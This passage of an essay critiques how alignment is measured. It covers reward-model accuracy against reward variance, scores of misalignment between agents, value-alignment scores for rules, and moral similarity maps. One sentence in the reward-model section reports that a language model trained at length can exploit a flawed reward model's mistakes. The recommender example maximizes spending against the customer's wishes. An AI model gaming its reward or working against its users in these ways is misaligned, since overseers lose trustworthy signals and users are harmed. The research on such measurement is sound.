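Razin and colleagues show that accuracy is also a poor guide to what happens when developers train a language model with the reward model. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the language model's usual answers all get nearly the same reward, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them all correctly. Reward variance measures how much the rewards vary across answers drawn from the language model.

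The first theorem in the paper gives a minimum training time for raising the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance. Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often. If their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, the variance is 0.17. If the rewards are instead 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order is the same, but the variance is 2,500 times smaller and the minimum time is about 14 times longer.

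A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a much higher reward to one answer that really is good.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal rewards. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing variances. The table shows three of the six models.

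| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, little separation | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

The first two rows show a failure at step 4. Which reward model is more accurate depends on where the answers come from, and a benchmark can contain answers that the language model would rarely give.

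The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across all the rewards tested, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. As Razin and colleagues note, the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. There were only seven rewards, and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. With longer training, a language model can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes, and the true reward may then fall.

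The experiment also illustrates step 2. The "human" preferences came from another reward model, ArmoRM, because asking people would have been expensive. This is reasonable for a study of training speed, but the accuracies in the table measure agreement with ArmoRM rather than with people.

Whether low variance matters depends on how developers use the reward model. If they have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. The best reward model also varied with the language model it trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

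Reward variance fails the rescaling test because doubling every reward quadruples it, which is why Razin and colleagues normalize first. However, the scale of the rewards does affect training. The training objective is the expected reward minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. Two reward models that represent exactly the same preferences can therefore produce different language models.

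### Misalignment in a group

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, score a whole group of humans and AIs. Each agent has a goal in each problem area, and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. For each pair of goals, c is the probability that the two are incompatible. The misalignment between agents 1 and 2 in one area is

c × √(w₁ · w₂)

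The group's score averages this over all pairs of agents, then over all areas.

In the paper's main example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system interact over food and household goods. The customer wants convenient, cheap food and wants to avoid impulse buying. The recommender's goal in both areas is to maximize the bill, which hardly conflicts with the customer's goal for food (c = 0.1) but conflicts badly with the customer's goal for household goods (c = 0.9). Misalignment is 0.09 for food, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall.

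The common scale is in the weights, where 1 is the most any agent can care. The customer's weights are 0.8 for food and 0.6 for household goods. Halving both leaves the customer's relative priorities unchanged but lowers overall misalignment from 0.26 to 0.20. The score therefore depends on whether the customer cares as much as the retailer does, which is a comparison of units. Stuff (2025), in an article presenting the framework to general readers, states that the research assumes we can compare what humans want with what AI wants.

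We could remove this dependence by dividing each agent's weights by that agent's largest weight, which gives an overall score of 0.29. But this sets another exchange rate between agents, because it counts everyone's top priority equally. Kierans and colleagues tried scaling each agent's weights to add up to a fixed total, but rejected this method because the score then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities.

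The problem remains with one human and one AI. Halving all the AI's weights cuts its misalignment with the human by 29%, although its goals and priorities do not change. This would make sense if the weights measured how readily an AI gives way in a conflict, which observers could test. But in a second example, about a self-driving car and a pedestrian, the car's weights come from the penalties in a driving-simulation contest, and Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's. Nobody measured the ratio between the car's weight for avoiding a collision with a pedestrian (0.50) and the pedestrian's (0.99).

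The score also needs careful interpretation at step 7. If a human and an AI have incompatible goals and both care as much as possible, their misalignment is 1. In a large population split evenly between the same two goals, misalignment is only about 0.5, because about half of all pairs share a goal.

### Scoring the rules an AI follows

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) scores a rule of behaviour, such as "always drive slowly". For a value such as safety, each agent has a number between −1 and 1 for how much better or worse a change from one state of the world to the next is. The rule's alignment is the average of these numbers over every step of every path the rule allows. In the paper's example, always driving slowly keeps a car safe and scores 0 for safety, while driving fast when it is safe to do so can lead to an accident and scores about −0.22.

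For one person and one value, multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant doesn't change which rule scores higher. But Barez and Torr average over agents, which assumes a common scale. Suppose a rule scores 0.3 for a passenger and −0.2 for a pedestrian. The average is 0.05, so the rule looks like an improvement. Halving the passenger's numbers lowers the average to −0.025, and the rule looks harmful. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1 doesn't solve this, because it only assumes that the largest possible change matters equally to everyone. Barez and Torr acknowledge that the method of combining people's scores can profoundly affect the result.

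They average over values in the same way, so safety and efficiency count equally even for someone who would give up a lot of one for a little of the other. This replaces the person's own trade-off with the designer's, although it doesn't compare utility between people.

A score of 0 is also hard to interpret because it means that nothing got better or worse on average. A car that is already wrecked and stays wrecked scores 0 for safety, the same as one that stays safe. Averaging over a long path also reduces a disaster's effect on the score. With the example's numbers, a car that crashes in its first two steps and stays wrecked for another 98 has an average of −0.006.

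### Distances between moral cases

In 2023 the philosophers Martin Peterson and Peter Gärdenfors proposed measuring alignment as distance in a conceptual space, a kind of map on which similar things are close together. People rate how morally similar cases are, and a statistical method places the cases so that the distances reflect the ratings. Each moral principle covers the region of cases closer to its typical example than to any other principle's. An AI is better aligned with a principle if its choices fall closer to that principle's region. One attraction of the method is that it needs no utility function.

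*Can we use conceptual spaces to model moral principles?* (Verheyen and Peterson, 2020) surveyed 475 engineering ethics students about ten cases. Five moral principles appeared in the maps built from the students' combined ratings, despite notable differences between individuals. Combining the ratings assumes a common scale, so that a 6 from one student means the same as a 6 from another. Suppose one student rates two pairs of cases 6 and 4 for similarity, and another rates them 2 and 9. The averages are 4 and 6.5, which match the second student's ordering only because that student uses more of the scale. If we first rescale each student's ratings to run from 0 to 1, the two pairs tie.

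For one human and one AI, we could avoid this by building the map from that person's ratings alone. Even then, a short distance doesn't show that the person would lose little, because two cases can be morally similar while one has much higher stakes. Critics have also objected that asking how "morally similar" two cases are is too vague to have a definite answer.

### Reporting a score

| Score | Scale that everyone shares | Separate rescaling | How it combines people | What the number leaves open |
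|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Equally spaced answers with the same meaning for everyone | No utilities, but temperature changes the score | Counts heads | How strongly people feel |
| Durmus and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* | Answers with the same meaning for everyone | No utilities, but temperature changes the score | Counts heads | Whether differing answers are close or opposed |
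| Reward-model accuracy | None for a single rater | Passes | Pools raters' choices | Strength of preference and speed of training |
| Kierans and colleagues | Caring, from 0 to 1 | Fails | Averages over pairs of agents | Whether agents agree or just don't care |
| Barez and Torr | Improvement, from −1 to 1 | For one person, the order of rules survives but the number doesn't | Averages over agents | Whether a steady state is good or bad |
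| Peterson and Gärdenfors | Similarity ratings | Passes only if each person's ratings are normalized | Pools ratings | What the human would lose |

An honest report can cover most of the seven steps in one sentence. For AI A in the running example, it could read: "On five equally weighted outcomes, AI A's utilities have a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with one person's, both estimated from choices between gambles; rescaling either party's utilities doesn't change this figure, but leaving out the catastrophe lowers it to −1, and the person could lose up to 51% of the range between their best and worst outcomes by letting A choose between gambles for them."

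A score for a population also needs a sentence explaining how users were weighted, such as "We averaged across 1,000 users after scaling everyone's utilities to the same variance, which reflects our choice about how much each user should count, not a measurement of how much each one cares."
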